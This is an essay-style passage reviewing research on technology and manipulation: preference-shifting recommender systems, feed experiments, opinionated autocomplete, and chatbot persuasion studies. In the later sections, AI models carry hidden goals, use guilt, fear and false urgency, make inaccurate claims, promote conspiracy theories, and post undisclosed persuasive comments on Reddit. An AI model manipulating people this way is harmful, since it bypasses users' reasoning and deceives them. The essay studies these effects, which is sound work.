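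Riggio thinks they let the companies off too lightly. He dislikes their image of a slippery slope because it suggests that people are simply sliding, and hides who is acting and who benefits. In his view, technology companies manipulate people's desire for the easiest route in order to enrich a small elite. This is a fair point about responsibility. A company that slips in a harsh term because it knows its customers click without thinking is exploiting that habit, and the concept of manipulation fits. But while the profit motive explains why companies want a quick click, it doesn't explain why it would be bad for people to lose the habit of deliberating, which the library's readers would lose too.

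### Reasonable choices with a bad result

Frischmann and Selinger call the wider problem humanity's techno-social dilemma. They model it on the tragedy of the commons, in which herders share a pasture. Each herder gains by adding another sheep and bears only a small part of the damage to the pasture, so they all add sheep until it is ruined. Similarly, it may be reasonable to accept each contract, follow each route and buy each device, even if people who do all of this end up in a world where they seldom use their own judgment.

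The comparison is not exact, because a herder's extra sheep eats her neighbours' grass, while a person who clicks mainly affects her own habits. But clicking does some harm to other people too. As long as almost everyone accepts terms without reading them, a company gains little by writing terms worth reading, and one careful customer cannot change that. Similarly, if nearly everyone carries a phone, a town has less reason to maintain its street signs, which makes it harder for a visitor without a phone to find her way.

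The extreme end of this path is engineered determinism, an environment built so that people's behavior in it is fully predictable and controlled. The two men described how it might come about in their 2016 essay *Utopia?*. They imagine smart environments that work as their makers promise and gradually join up until they cover everywhere people live. The systems would aim for efficiency, productivity and happiness. No artificial intelligence enslaves anyone in this story, and they accept that society could change direction at any time.

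Nothing in the evidence on advertising or pension defaults suggests that such control is near. Frischmann and Selinger themselves think people will probably never become fully programmable, and are more concerned about what people may lose as they become more programmable.

### What "dehumanising" means

In *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, a chapter in a book edited by Kevin Werbach, Frischmann and Selinger (2020) distinguish being human from what matters about being human. Being human is a fact about a person that nobody can take away, and it entitles her to respect. They therefore do not claim that a woman who follows her phone's directions to the dentist is less than human. What matters about being human is a set of capacities and ideals that people value and hand on to later generations, such as thinking for oneself, forming relationships and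 having free will. By free will they mean the ability to reflect on one's beliefs, preferences and values and to determine them. Slavery, for example, deprives a person of much of what matters about being human, although she remains human. An environment that does this to any degree dehumanises people.

Frischmann and Selinger use a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick to argue that these capacities matter apart from the happiness they bring. Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experience she wanted, such as being a great novelist, without her realising it was simulated. He thought it would be a mistake to plug in. Frischmann and Selinger add a variation in which life on the machine would feel exactly the same as life off it. Someone who cares only about how life feels should be willing to flip a coin to decide whether to plug in. Frischmann and Selinger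 suspect most people would refuse, because they want their choices to be their own.

Their own version, the Experience Machine n.0, is a smart environment that covers the whole Earth and gives everybody the greatest possible happiness at the lowest social cost, which might mean teaching people to want very little. Nozick asked whether to plug oneself in, but they ask whether to build such a world for everyone, including people not yet born, who could not opt out.

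Frischmann and Selinger believe that few people would build what the thought experiment describes. The philosopher Peter Singer was less sure when they asked him. He replied that optimum happiness for all sentient beings, forever, would be "a greater value than democracy" if it were really achievable. Singer accepts what this view implies, and a thought experiment can show those implications but can't refute the view.

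His answer illustrates a more general objection that people disagree about what matters about being human. Frischmann and Selinger make this disagreement part of their argument. They say that because there are many reasonable views of a good life, nobody should build a world that leaves room for only one. This argument works well against the Experience Machine n.0, which would settle the question for everyone.

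The argument works less well against navigation apps. A man who sees no value in a sense of direction is living by his own view of a good life, which pluralism also protects. Frischmann and Selinger could answer that he may hold this view only because he grew up with a phone. But they concede that earlier generations shaped people's attachment to free will in much the same way. So the objection still holds in everyday cases. To show that someone is worse off for losing a skill, Frischmann and Selinger need a reason that the person could recognise, such as the danger of being stranded when a phone dies.

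### Freedom to be off

Frischmann and Selinger conclude that people need two kinds of freedom. Freedom from engineered determinism requires surroundings that leave people room to form and act on their own intentions. The freedom to be off means being able to spend some meaningful part of life away from systems built to shape one's behaviour. Frischmann insists that people must actually be able to use this freedom, and that a right to refuse is not enough if someone who refuses loses her job or her friends.

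The freedom to be off suits the navigation case well. A driver can keep her skill by turning off the app on a road she half knows and accepting a few wrong turns. A hospital could likewise have its doctors carry out some examinations without AI, though it would have to consider what patients might lose. This freedom is harder to exercise with contracts, because someone who refuses every "I agree" button may have to give up online banking or her children's school website. Frischmann and Selinger suggest slowing people down before they agree, but Riggio expects users to resist anything that delays them. And a customer who did slow down and read every page would still have to accept the terms as written or go without the service.

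## Recommendation feeds and text suggestions: influence nobody intended

The designers of the button on a contract page know what it does, even if it affects people in ways they did not intend. The people who run a social media feed may not know what the feed does. A feed depends on a recommender system, software that chooses which posts or videos each user sees. Engineers set the system's goal, such as keeping people watching or clicking, and the system learns from records of past behaviour how to achieve it. If changing what users like helps achieve that goal, their tastes may change without anyone having planned it.

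### How changing someone's tastes can pay

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes the mechanism with a simple model. At time t a user has preferences uₜ, a list of numbers for how much she likes each kind of content. The system offers a selection and she picks an item, xₜ. Her engagement is rₜ = uₜ · xₜ, which multiplies her liking for each kind of content by how much of it the item contains and adds up the results. A short-sighted system maximises rₜ at each step, while a long-horizon system maximises a total, such as r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀ over ten days. The two systems can behave very differently because what she watches today affects uₜ₊₁, her preferences tomorrow.

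Suppose a woman would watch a cooking video for five minutes and an angry political video for two, so that u₁ = (5, 2). The system shows her one video a day. Her interest in cooking never changes, but each political video makes her watch the next one two minutes longer, up to a maximum of ten minutes. Over ten days, she watches for 50 minutes if the system shows her only cooking videos and 80 minutes if it shows her only political ones (2, 4, 6 and 8 minutes on the first four days, then 10 minutes on each of the other six).

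A short-sighted system never shows the first political video, because doing so would lose three minutes that day. Over four days the two policies tie at 20 minutes each, and over any longer period the system does better by changing her tastes first. It therefore has an incentive to change them, in the technical sense that doing so raises its reward in training. This incentive is not a motive, and it can exist without any engineer knowing about it. The reward counts minutes, whether she wanted the video from the start or came to want it. By her first-day tastes, though, ten political videos are worth only 20 minutes to her, compared with 50 for ten cooking videos.

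Carroll and colleagues demonstrated the effect with simulated users. They trained the long-horizon system by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to repeat whatever earned a reward. They borrowed from economics the assumption that users drift towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Users with certain preferences also chose more predictably, so the system could get more engagement from them. The long-horizon system moved users well away from their initial preferences and left them with similar ones to each other. The short-sighted system moved them in the same direction, but less far.

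| How the simulation valued what users chose | Short-sighted system | Long-horizon system | Long-horizon system with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By their preferences at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system earned 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. The last column is for a system whose reward also included the other two scores, so shifting users' preferences lowered its reward. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting loss of engagement slight, but it was about 30%, which would be a large loss for a company that depends on advertising.

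They deliberately built a setting in which a system would act on its incentive, and they say that real settings may differ. The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but not that any platform's feed works this way. Their more practical contribution is a way to test a recommender before release. A company can use past records to train a model of how its users' choices change, then run the proposed recommender on that model. In the simulation, this method ranked the systems correctly, even though some of its estimates were well off.

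Later work has tested parts of the mechanism on people. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) concludes from a controlled experiment that combining personalised rankings with rewards for engagement makes audiences more polarised and their reading more extreme.

 The experiment concerned rankings based on popularity, so audiences can apparently move towards extremes without any software that plans ahead.

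A system that optimises only for the short term may also be unsafe. Engineers repeatedly retrain and adjust such systems, and if they keep the versions that earn more over the years, the company is optimising for the long term even though the software is not. It is hard to establish whether this has happened on a real platform, because outside researchers seldom get access and companies have little reason to publish proof that their products manipulate people.

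### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Whether a system that shifts people's tastes is manipulating them depends on how manipulation is defined. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) organise possible definitions along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They find difficulties with each.

Incentives are the easiest to find on paper. Researchers draw a diagram of what affects what, and look for a path from the system's choices through the user's state of mind to the system's reward. In the cooking example, the path runs from today's video through tomorrow's tastes to tomorrow's viewing time. Training a chatbot on users' ratings can reward flattery in much the same way. But a system with too little data or training may never act on an incentive, and a system with random settings could, by an extremely unlikely chance, behave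 manipulatively without having learned to. The diagram also needs separate boxes for a person's beliefs and preferences, which the system may not represent separately.

Intent is supposed to separate flukes from systematic behaviour. Under the 2023 paper's definition, a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Carroll and colleagues do not claim that software has a mind, and they insist that designers remain responsible for what it does. But there is no agreed way to tell when a system is planning. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose, roughly, that a system intends an action if it had an alternative and the action was at least as good as any other, judged by the system's own goal and its own model of the world. A chess program that searches through future moves has a model that one can examine, but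 many trained systems do not. For example, reinforcement learning can train a recommender to show political videos to a certain kind of user. It may have learned to do so because showing them changed people's tastes during training, but the system need not contain any prediction that this user's tastes will change.

Another proposal relies less on looking inside the system. Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. One could retrain the recommender in the cooking example on users whose tastes never change. If it then stopped showing political videos, it had been showing them because they changed users' tastes. This is a sensible test of what the behaviour depends on, but most people mean more than that by intention.

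Leaving intent out of the definition also causes a problem. A system that is still learning tries actions at random, and one of them might covertly harm a user and happen to raise the reward. Carroll and colleagues think a definition is too loose if it counts a single accident of this kind as manipulation.

They think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, because they regard an influence that someone knows about as persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if not. But it is unclear what a user has to know. She may know that software chooses her videos without knowing what it optimises, how engineers trained it, or what it has learned about her, which the engineers may not know either. Asking users whether they noticed an influence is also unreliable, because the question can prompt them to say yes.

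Harm is the aspect of manipulation people care about most, and it is the hardest to measure without taking sides. Counting all intentional influence on users as manipulation, harmful or not, would avoid the need to measure harm, but it would also condemn a tutoring program that chooses exercises to improve a student's grasp of mathematics, even though the purpose of using the program is to change what she believes.

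### What feeds do to political attitudes

Field experiments can at least show whether feeds change people. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Participants got either X's algorithmic feed or one that showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers worked without the company's cooperation, and 4,965 people completed the study.

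Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased people's engagement and moved their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 of a standard deviation in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching did not change party allegiance or affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel about their own party and the other one. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any political attitude.

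The accounts people followed help explain this asymmetry. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed more posts by political activists and less than half as many by news organisations, and people new to it began following conservative activists. They would have kept seeing those activists' posts after going back to the chronological feed. This may also explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed during the 2020 election, found no effect on attitudes. By then the algorithm had influenced whom people followed. However, the positive result on X comes from 1,206 participants who had chosen the chronological feed themselves, and who may react to an algorithm differently from people who never changed the default.

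It is unclear whether anyone intended the shift. The experiment took place after Elon Musk had bought the company but before he publicly endorsed Trump, and an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different owners. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one, so the software may have promoted whatever was popular, though an owner's politics could produce the same pattern. Participants' views would have changed in the same way either way, but under a definition that requires intent, this would be manipulation only if the owner's politics were the cause.

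Other researchers have changed feeds on purpose. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned participants to the platforms' usual rankings or one of five alternatives. Some of these promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, and another added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum. Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 of a standard deviation, or about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for partisan violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences.

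This result is small, significant only at the 5% level, and one of ten main outcomes, so it would not be convincing by itself. But all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found a 2.1-point reduction in 2025 after moving hostile partisan posts down the feed on X for ten days. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so changing phone feeds as well could have a larger effect.

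The alternative rankings reduced time spent by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but increased it by 0.32 on X. If X's own ranking had been the best possible for keeping people on the site, replacing it should have reduced the time they spent there. This counts against the idea that feeds have already been optimized to change users in whatever way maximizes engagement. More generally, these experiments show that a ranking can change attitudes, but not that any system learned to change them because doing so increased engagement.

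They are also awkward for definitions that require intent. Stray and colleagues meant to change how people felt about their political opponents, and did not tell participants which ranking they had. X's engineers may have had no such aim. The researchers' influence therefore has more of the usual features of manipulation than the company's, even though the participants had given informed consent and the researchers were trying to reduce hostility.

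### Writing with an opinionated assistant

A feed affects what people read, while an autocomplete tool affects what they write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, while others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, an early language model given hidden instructions to argue for one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it. They were also more likely to report the same opinion in a survey afterwards.

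Jakesch and colleagues call this "latent persuasion" and compare it to a default. The assistant makes some opinions easier to express than others, which can happen without anyone planning it. In their experiment, however, the researchers chose the bias deliberately. With a single hidden instruction, the model tended to follow writers who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before each writer's latest sentence. A bias that a model picked up by accident from its training data would probably be easier for such writers to override.

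Several of the same researchers published a larger study in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Those whose assistant favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Even the people who accepted none of the suggestions, about 30%, shifted. A third group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less, so the arguments alone do not account for the whole effect.

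The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, fracking or genetically modified organisms. The views of people who wrote with the assistant again moved towards its position, while the views of those who wrote alone did not. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of participants called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

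Warnings made no difference, whether they came before or after the task. Accounts vary on how specific the warnings were. Science News compares them to the standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes, which doesn't mention bias. But Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that they told people the AI would be biased, "and nothing helped". If Naaman is right, the result resembles the findings on disclosed pension-style defaults, except that it concerns opinions. It is still unknown how long the shift lasts or what causes it. People may infer their opinions from what they have just written, adjust them to match it, or have the assistant's arguments freshest in mind.

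### Dropping intention from the definition

Suppose a company releases an assistant that leans towards one side of the death penalty debate because its training data did. The influence is hidden and at least partly bypasses users' reasoning, but nobody has an ulterior purpose. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, so by their definition this isn't manipulation. Critics can either accept that and object to the assistant on other grounds, or remove intention from the definition.

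Klenk chooses the second. He proposes asking whether an influence is non-accidental in *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), a Cardiff University blog post. An influence can be non-accidental because someone intended it or because of what a system does. YouTube's recommender keeps people watching because its designers optimised it for engagement, so its influence is non-accidental even if nobody chose a particular video. This test works well for the random trials of a system that is still learning. It works less well for the opinionated assistant, because nobody optimised the assistant to spread its view of the death penalty. The opinion is a by-product, and by-products seem to be accidental in Klenk's sense. The political shift on X may also be a by-product.

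Klenk's argument in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* doesn't depend on what a system is for. He separates manipulating from being manipulated, and argues that people's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. Othello would have the same complaint if Iago were a cyborg without intentions, because Othello cares about how he came by his belief. Injustice doesn't require a culprit either. The philosopher Miranda Fricker describes people who could not make sense of sexual harassment because their society had no concept for it. They suffered an injustice as knowers, though no particular person inflicted it on them. Klenk then supposes that people are entitled to the truth. On that assumption, a recommender that makes people more likely to believe falsehoods, such as that the 2020 American election was rigged, contributes to an injustice, and those who end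 up believing them have been manipulated.

Klenk makes a good case that people can have a complaint about what technology does to them, however it works. He is less convincing that the complaint is always manipulation. In one of his examples, underpasses are built so low that some of a city's residents cannot get to the public beach. He concludes that the architecture manipulates them, but most people would say that it excludes them and that they know it. His account also needs a theory of justice to classify anything, and once someone has shown that a feed violates an entitlement, calling it manipulation adds little to the objection.

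Klenk accepts that people can be manipulated without a manipulator, so they may have no one to blame. He thinks it matters more who has a duty to prevent the harm in future. In Cardiff University's *The Dark Side of Digital Influence* (2024), he warns that well-meaning organisations can drift into manipulation when they let software choose how to influence people. His indifference account fits such organisations well, but he is no longer sure that it can apply to the software itself, which cannot care about anyone's reasons.

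Marcia Baron takes a position in between, requiring a manipulator only to intend some aim and to be reckless about how she achieves it. On that view, a company that wants engagement and never checks how its feed gets it could be manipulating people, even if every particular effect surprises its engineers. And once a well-run experiment shows that a company's assistant shifts opinions, the company can no longer call the effect unforeseen if it leaves the assistant unchanged.

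### When old and new preferences disagree

Whatever we call the influence, we still need to say which changes in preference are bad. After ten days of political videos, the woman in the earlier example has preferences of (5, 10), so ten political videos are worth 100 minutes to her and ten cooking videos are worth 50. Under her original preferences, the political videos were worth 20 minutes and the cooking videos 50. Judged by the preferences she held at the time, she would have been right to refuse the political feed on the first day and to defend it on the tenth.

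Taking the original preferences as the standard favours caution, but it treats all change as loss, including what people learn from the news. Carroll and colleagues' other standard was how preferences would have developed "naturally", which they approximated with random recommendations. Yet nobody sees a random feed in ordinary life, and it is unclear whether having no recommender would mean a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. The experiments on X used different baselines, since Gauthier and colleagues compared the algorithm with a chronological feed while Stray and colleagues compared their rankings with the algorithm. Natural development may not be good either, as some people would have become more hostile to their opponents even without a recommender.

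Platforms could instead ask people what preferences they would like to have. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking after a change whether they approve of it. This respects people's judgment, though a platform that profits from their time has a reason to ignore their answers. Later approval is also weak evidence if the system has narrowed the interests by which people judge it, as in value capture.

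The philosophical literature on adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to what they can get, contains much graver examples. Klenk recalls Martha Nussbaum's account of Vasanti, an Indian woman who after years in an abusive marriage had come to regard abuse as a normal part of a woman's life. Her acceptance does not show that the marriage was good for her. David Enoch argues that such a preference is flawed because an injustice caused it. But the injustice has to be the right kind of cause. In Enoch's example, a hostage locked in a cellar with nothing but a piano comes to love playing it. Her captivity was unjust, but there is nothing wrong with her love of the piano.

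Enoch's approach gives a plausible answer if the political videos shown to the woman who used to watch cooking videos contained lies. Its answer is less definite if they were accurate and she became interested in politics, even though the system showed them only because her interest would grow. Someone who asks a feed to get her interested in mathematics has consented to that influence and has no complaint when it succeeds, but the woman in the example never asked for anything similar.

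Even a change that sounds good can be disputed. Participants in the experiment by Stray and colleagues felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own, which a committed campaigner might regard as a loss. The researchers respond that they want to make political conflict constructive, not to end it, and their participants had agreed to take part. A platform that applied the experimental ranking to everyone would affect millions of people who had not agreed to it, though they have not agreed to the effects of the current ranking either.

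## Chatbots that argue a case

An autocomplete assistant can shift a writer's opinion without her noticing any argument. A chatbot that argues for a policy is more open, because its user reads the case and can reply. If the case consists of reasons and evidence, it looks like rational persuasion, which critics of manipulation usually treat as the acceptable alternative. Recent experiments show that chatbots are very good at this kind of persuasion, and that some manipulate without being told to.

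### Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published nine experiments on manipulation by its model Gemini 3 Pro (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). The 10,101 participants were recruited in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Each considered one of three subjects: a public policy, such as police use of live facial recognition; how to divide an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one; or which of two health supplements to take. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and rated their view again.

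About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one side. The others chatted for at least five turns with Gemini, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. For half of these people, Gemini was also instructed to use manipulative cues, which are tactics that researchers count as signs of manipulation. For the other half, its instructions did not mention cues and ruled out inventing misinformation or deceiving anyone. Participants could then act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus for a trial of a supplement. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants the truth at the end.

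The eight cues came from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. The cues are appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on other people and institutions, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. A second language model checked all of Gemini's replies about public policy. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it was not.

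Both figures are rough, but the difference between them is more reliable than either one alone because the same model checked both groups. That model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on difficult ones, and on a small sample of the difficult ones its agreement with experts was only slightly better than chance.

The researchers also simulated conversations, with another language model playing the participant. Cues appeared in 64.5% of Gemini's replies when it was instructed to use them, 22.3% when it was only given a side to argue for, and 1.9% when it was simply told to help the user decide. Giving a model a side to argue for may therefore be enough to produce some manipulative tactics.

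The table gives the share of participants who moved towards the assigned side or acted in line with it, calculated from the study's counts. "Strengthened" covers people who started neutral or leaning that way and moved at least half of the remaining distance. "Switched" covers people who started on the other side and crossed the midpoint.

| Outcome | Cards | Gemini with a goal | Gemini with a goal and cues | Significant difference between the two Gemini groups? |
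|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | No |
| Policy: switched | 31% | 46% | 49% | No |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | No |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | No |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | Yes |
| Finance: switched | 35% | 62% | 65% | No |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | No |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | No |
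| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | Yes |
| Health: switched | 46% | 41% | 55% | Yes |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | No |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | No |

On public policy, asking Gemini for cues more than tripled their frequency but made no significant difference to any outcome. In finance and health, asking for cues changed some people's preferences, but it did not significantly change what people did in any area. Gemini clearly outperformed the cards on most measures in policy and finance. In health, Gemini without the request for cues was significantly worse than the cards at strengthening a preference. Participants found Gemini repetitive and not very knowledgeable about health, and the health cards, which were written as reviews by other users, were unusually persuasive. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain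 or America in 22 of 24 comparisons.

People were less likely to move towards Gemini's side, or act on it, in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other people and institutions. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Gemini may, for instance, have appealed to guilt because a participant was already resisting.

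### One hidden purpose, two verdicts

The two Gemini groups differed in how many cues the replies contained, but both involved a hidden goal. Participants in the health experiment thought they were trying out a new health platform and did not know that Gemini had instructions to favour one supplement. On the ulterior-motive account, the people who wrote those instructions manipulated the participants whether or not Gemini's replies appealed to guilt. Most replies in the group without requested cues contained none, so someone who only counted cues would not judge them manipulative.

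The ulterior-motive account also applies to the cards. The cards on public policy supposedly summarised opinions from top search results, but the researchers had chosen them to favour one side. If a concealed purpose is enough for manipulation, the experiments compared three ways of manipulating people and had no unmanipulated group.

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. They regard this as a harm in itself, even if the attempt fails. They also say that rational persuasion depends on transparent goals, so by their definition Gemini's cue-free replies were not rational persuasion either. These replies belong to a category that the study's method does not measure.

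Some cues are also not clearly manipulative. Their definition of an appeal to fear requires someone to exaggerate a danger or make one up, so a judge has to know how large the danger is. Their definition of an appeal to guilt does not require the guilt to be unwarranted, so it could include an honest reminder that someone has broken a promise. On Noggle's trickery account, that reminder is manipulative only if the speaker thinks the guilt is undeserved.

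### Persuading with facts

Cues added little on public policy, so most of the persuasion must have come from something else. A much larger set of experiments suggests it was information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about political issues. The model argued for an assigned position using one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or presenting facts and evidence.

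Telling the model to use facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to moral values did worse than this basic instruction, and personalising the argument added less than half a point. Each extra factual claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. A month after talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, people retained 36% to 42% of the original change.

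The more persuasive chatbots tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but a newer version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% accuracy when it was told to concentrate on facts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling one model to make things up produced more false claims without making it more persuasive.

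In Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots that argued for political candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland also persuaded people mainly with facts and evidence. Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions* that chatbots in the two projects often did better than television advertisements. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). In the accompanying commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that a model may have more information about one side than the other, and so spread more errors for one side even when it is instructed to be truthful.

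Evidence is mixed on whether conversation is more persuasive than a static message. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, but Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Tailoring made little difference in either project.

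*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the finding about factual claims with newer models and much stronger human competition. It compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI also did better than professional fundraisers when people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

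A debater typically took 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. These limits may have had other effects too, but humans who made more claims also tended to be more persuasive.

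Between five and ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers offered people a second chance to give, about four and a half months after the first.

### Can anyone weigh 37 claims?

The median conversation in the 2026 study's first experiment lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims would mean roughly one every 23 seconds, leaving little time to weigh each. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons more claims might persuade more people. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people may treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The first two are compatible with people considering the arguments. The third is much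 closer to bypassing their reasoning, even though every sentence looks like a reason.

Some evidence supports the third explanation. People were hardly more likely to suspect an inaccurate persuader of making things up than an accurate one, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. But the experiments do not show that people stopped thinking, because opinions adopted without much scrutiny usually fade faster, and the AI's effects lasted at least as well as those of the slower human persuaders. Still, people could not tell good evidence from bad, which is a serious problem if their freedom to reject the evidence is what makes this kind of influence acceptable.

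### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

The same ability can correct false beliefs. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes two experiments, with 472 and 1,042 participants, on Americans who believed conspiracy theories about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 or the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Researchers recruited them within days of each event. People who discussed the theory with a language model ended up believing it less than those who talked to one about something irrelevant or read a fact sheet. One to two months later, they also believed other conspiracy theories less, though only in some analyses.

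Here too, the model had instructions to change people's minds. If a user's not knowing about such instructions were enough to make a conversation manipulative, an undisclosed attempt to correct a false belief would be manipulation even if it used only good evidence. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* goes further and holds that a lack of transparency always bypasses a person's rational decision-making. That is too strong, because people can assess evidence without knowing why they were given it.

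However, the method also works for falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model whose instructions allowed it to lie. Belief in the theory rose substantially when the model argued for it and fell when the model argued against it. Participants rated the models that promoted the theory as more informative than those that argued against it. But arguments against a theory produced more large changes of mind than arguments for it, and a later correction reversed the effect of the arguments for it.

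People cannot rely on how a conversation feels, so telling them more about the chatbot might help. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT correct people's misconceptions about economic policy. Warning participants that the model was biased against their party reduced the corrections' effect by only 28%. The corrections were accurate, so the warning also made people less responsive to true information, which is a drawback of any general warning.

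More specific disclosure can have a much larger effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that marks manipulative wording in a chatbot's replies, explains the tactic and names the hidden incentive behind it. They had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Those who used the interface moved 78% less towards that objective than those who did not.

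The interface worked much better than the warnings about targeted advertisements and autocomplete, and the result supports Susser and colleagues' view that people need to know what strategy someone is using on them, and why. But every participant in the experiment faced a harmful chatbot, so rejecting its advice was always sensible. The experiment does not show whether the interface would also put people off good advice by flagging an honest chatbot.

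### The experiment on Reddit

The participants in these experiments knew they were taking part in research, but in 2025 it emerged that University of Zurich researchers had tested chatbots on people who did not. For about four months, their bots joined debates on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the bots posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 "deltas". Users award a delta to a comment that changes or seriously challenges their view, and the bots earned about one for every 13 comments. Personalised comments did best, unlike in the British experiments, but the Zurich researchers never published their results in full.

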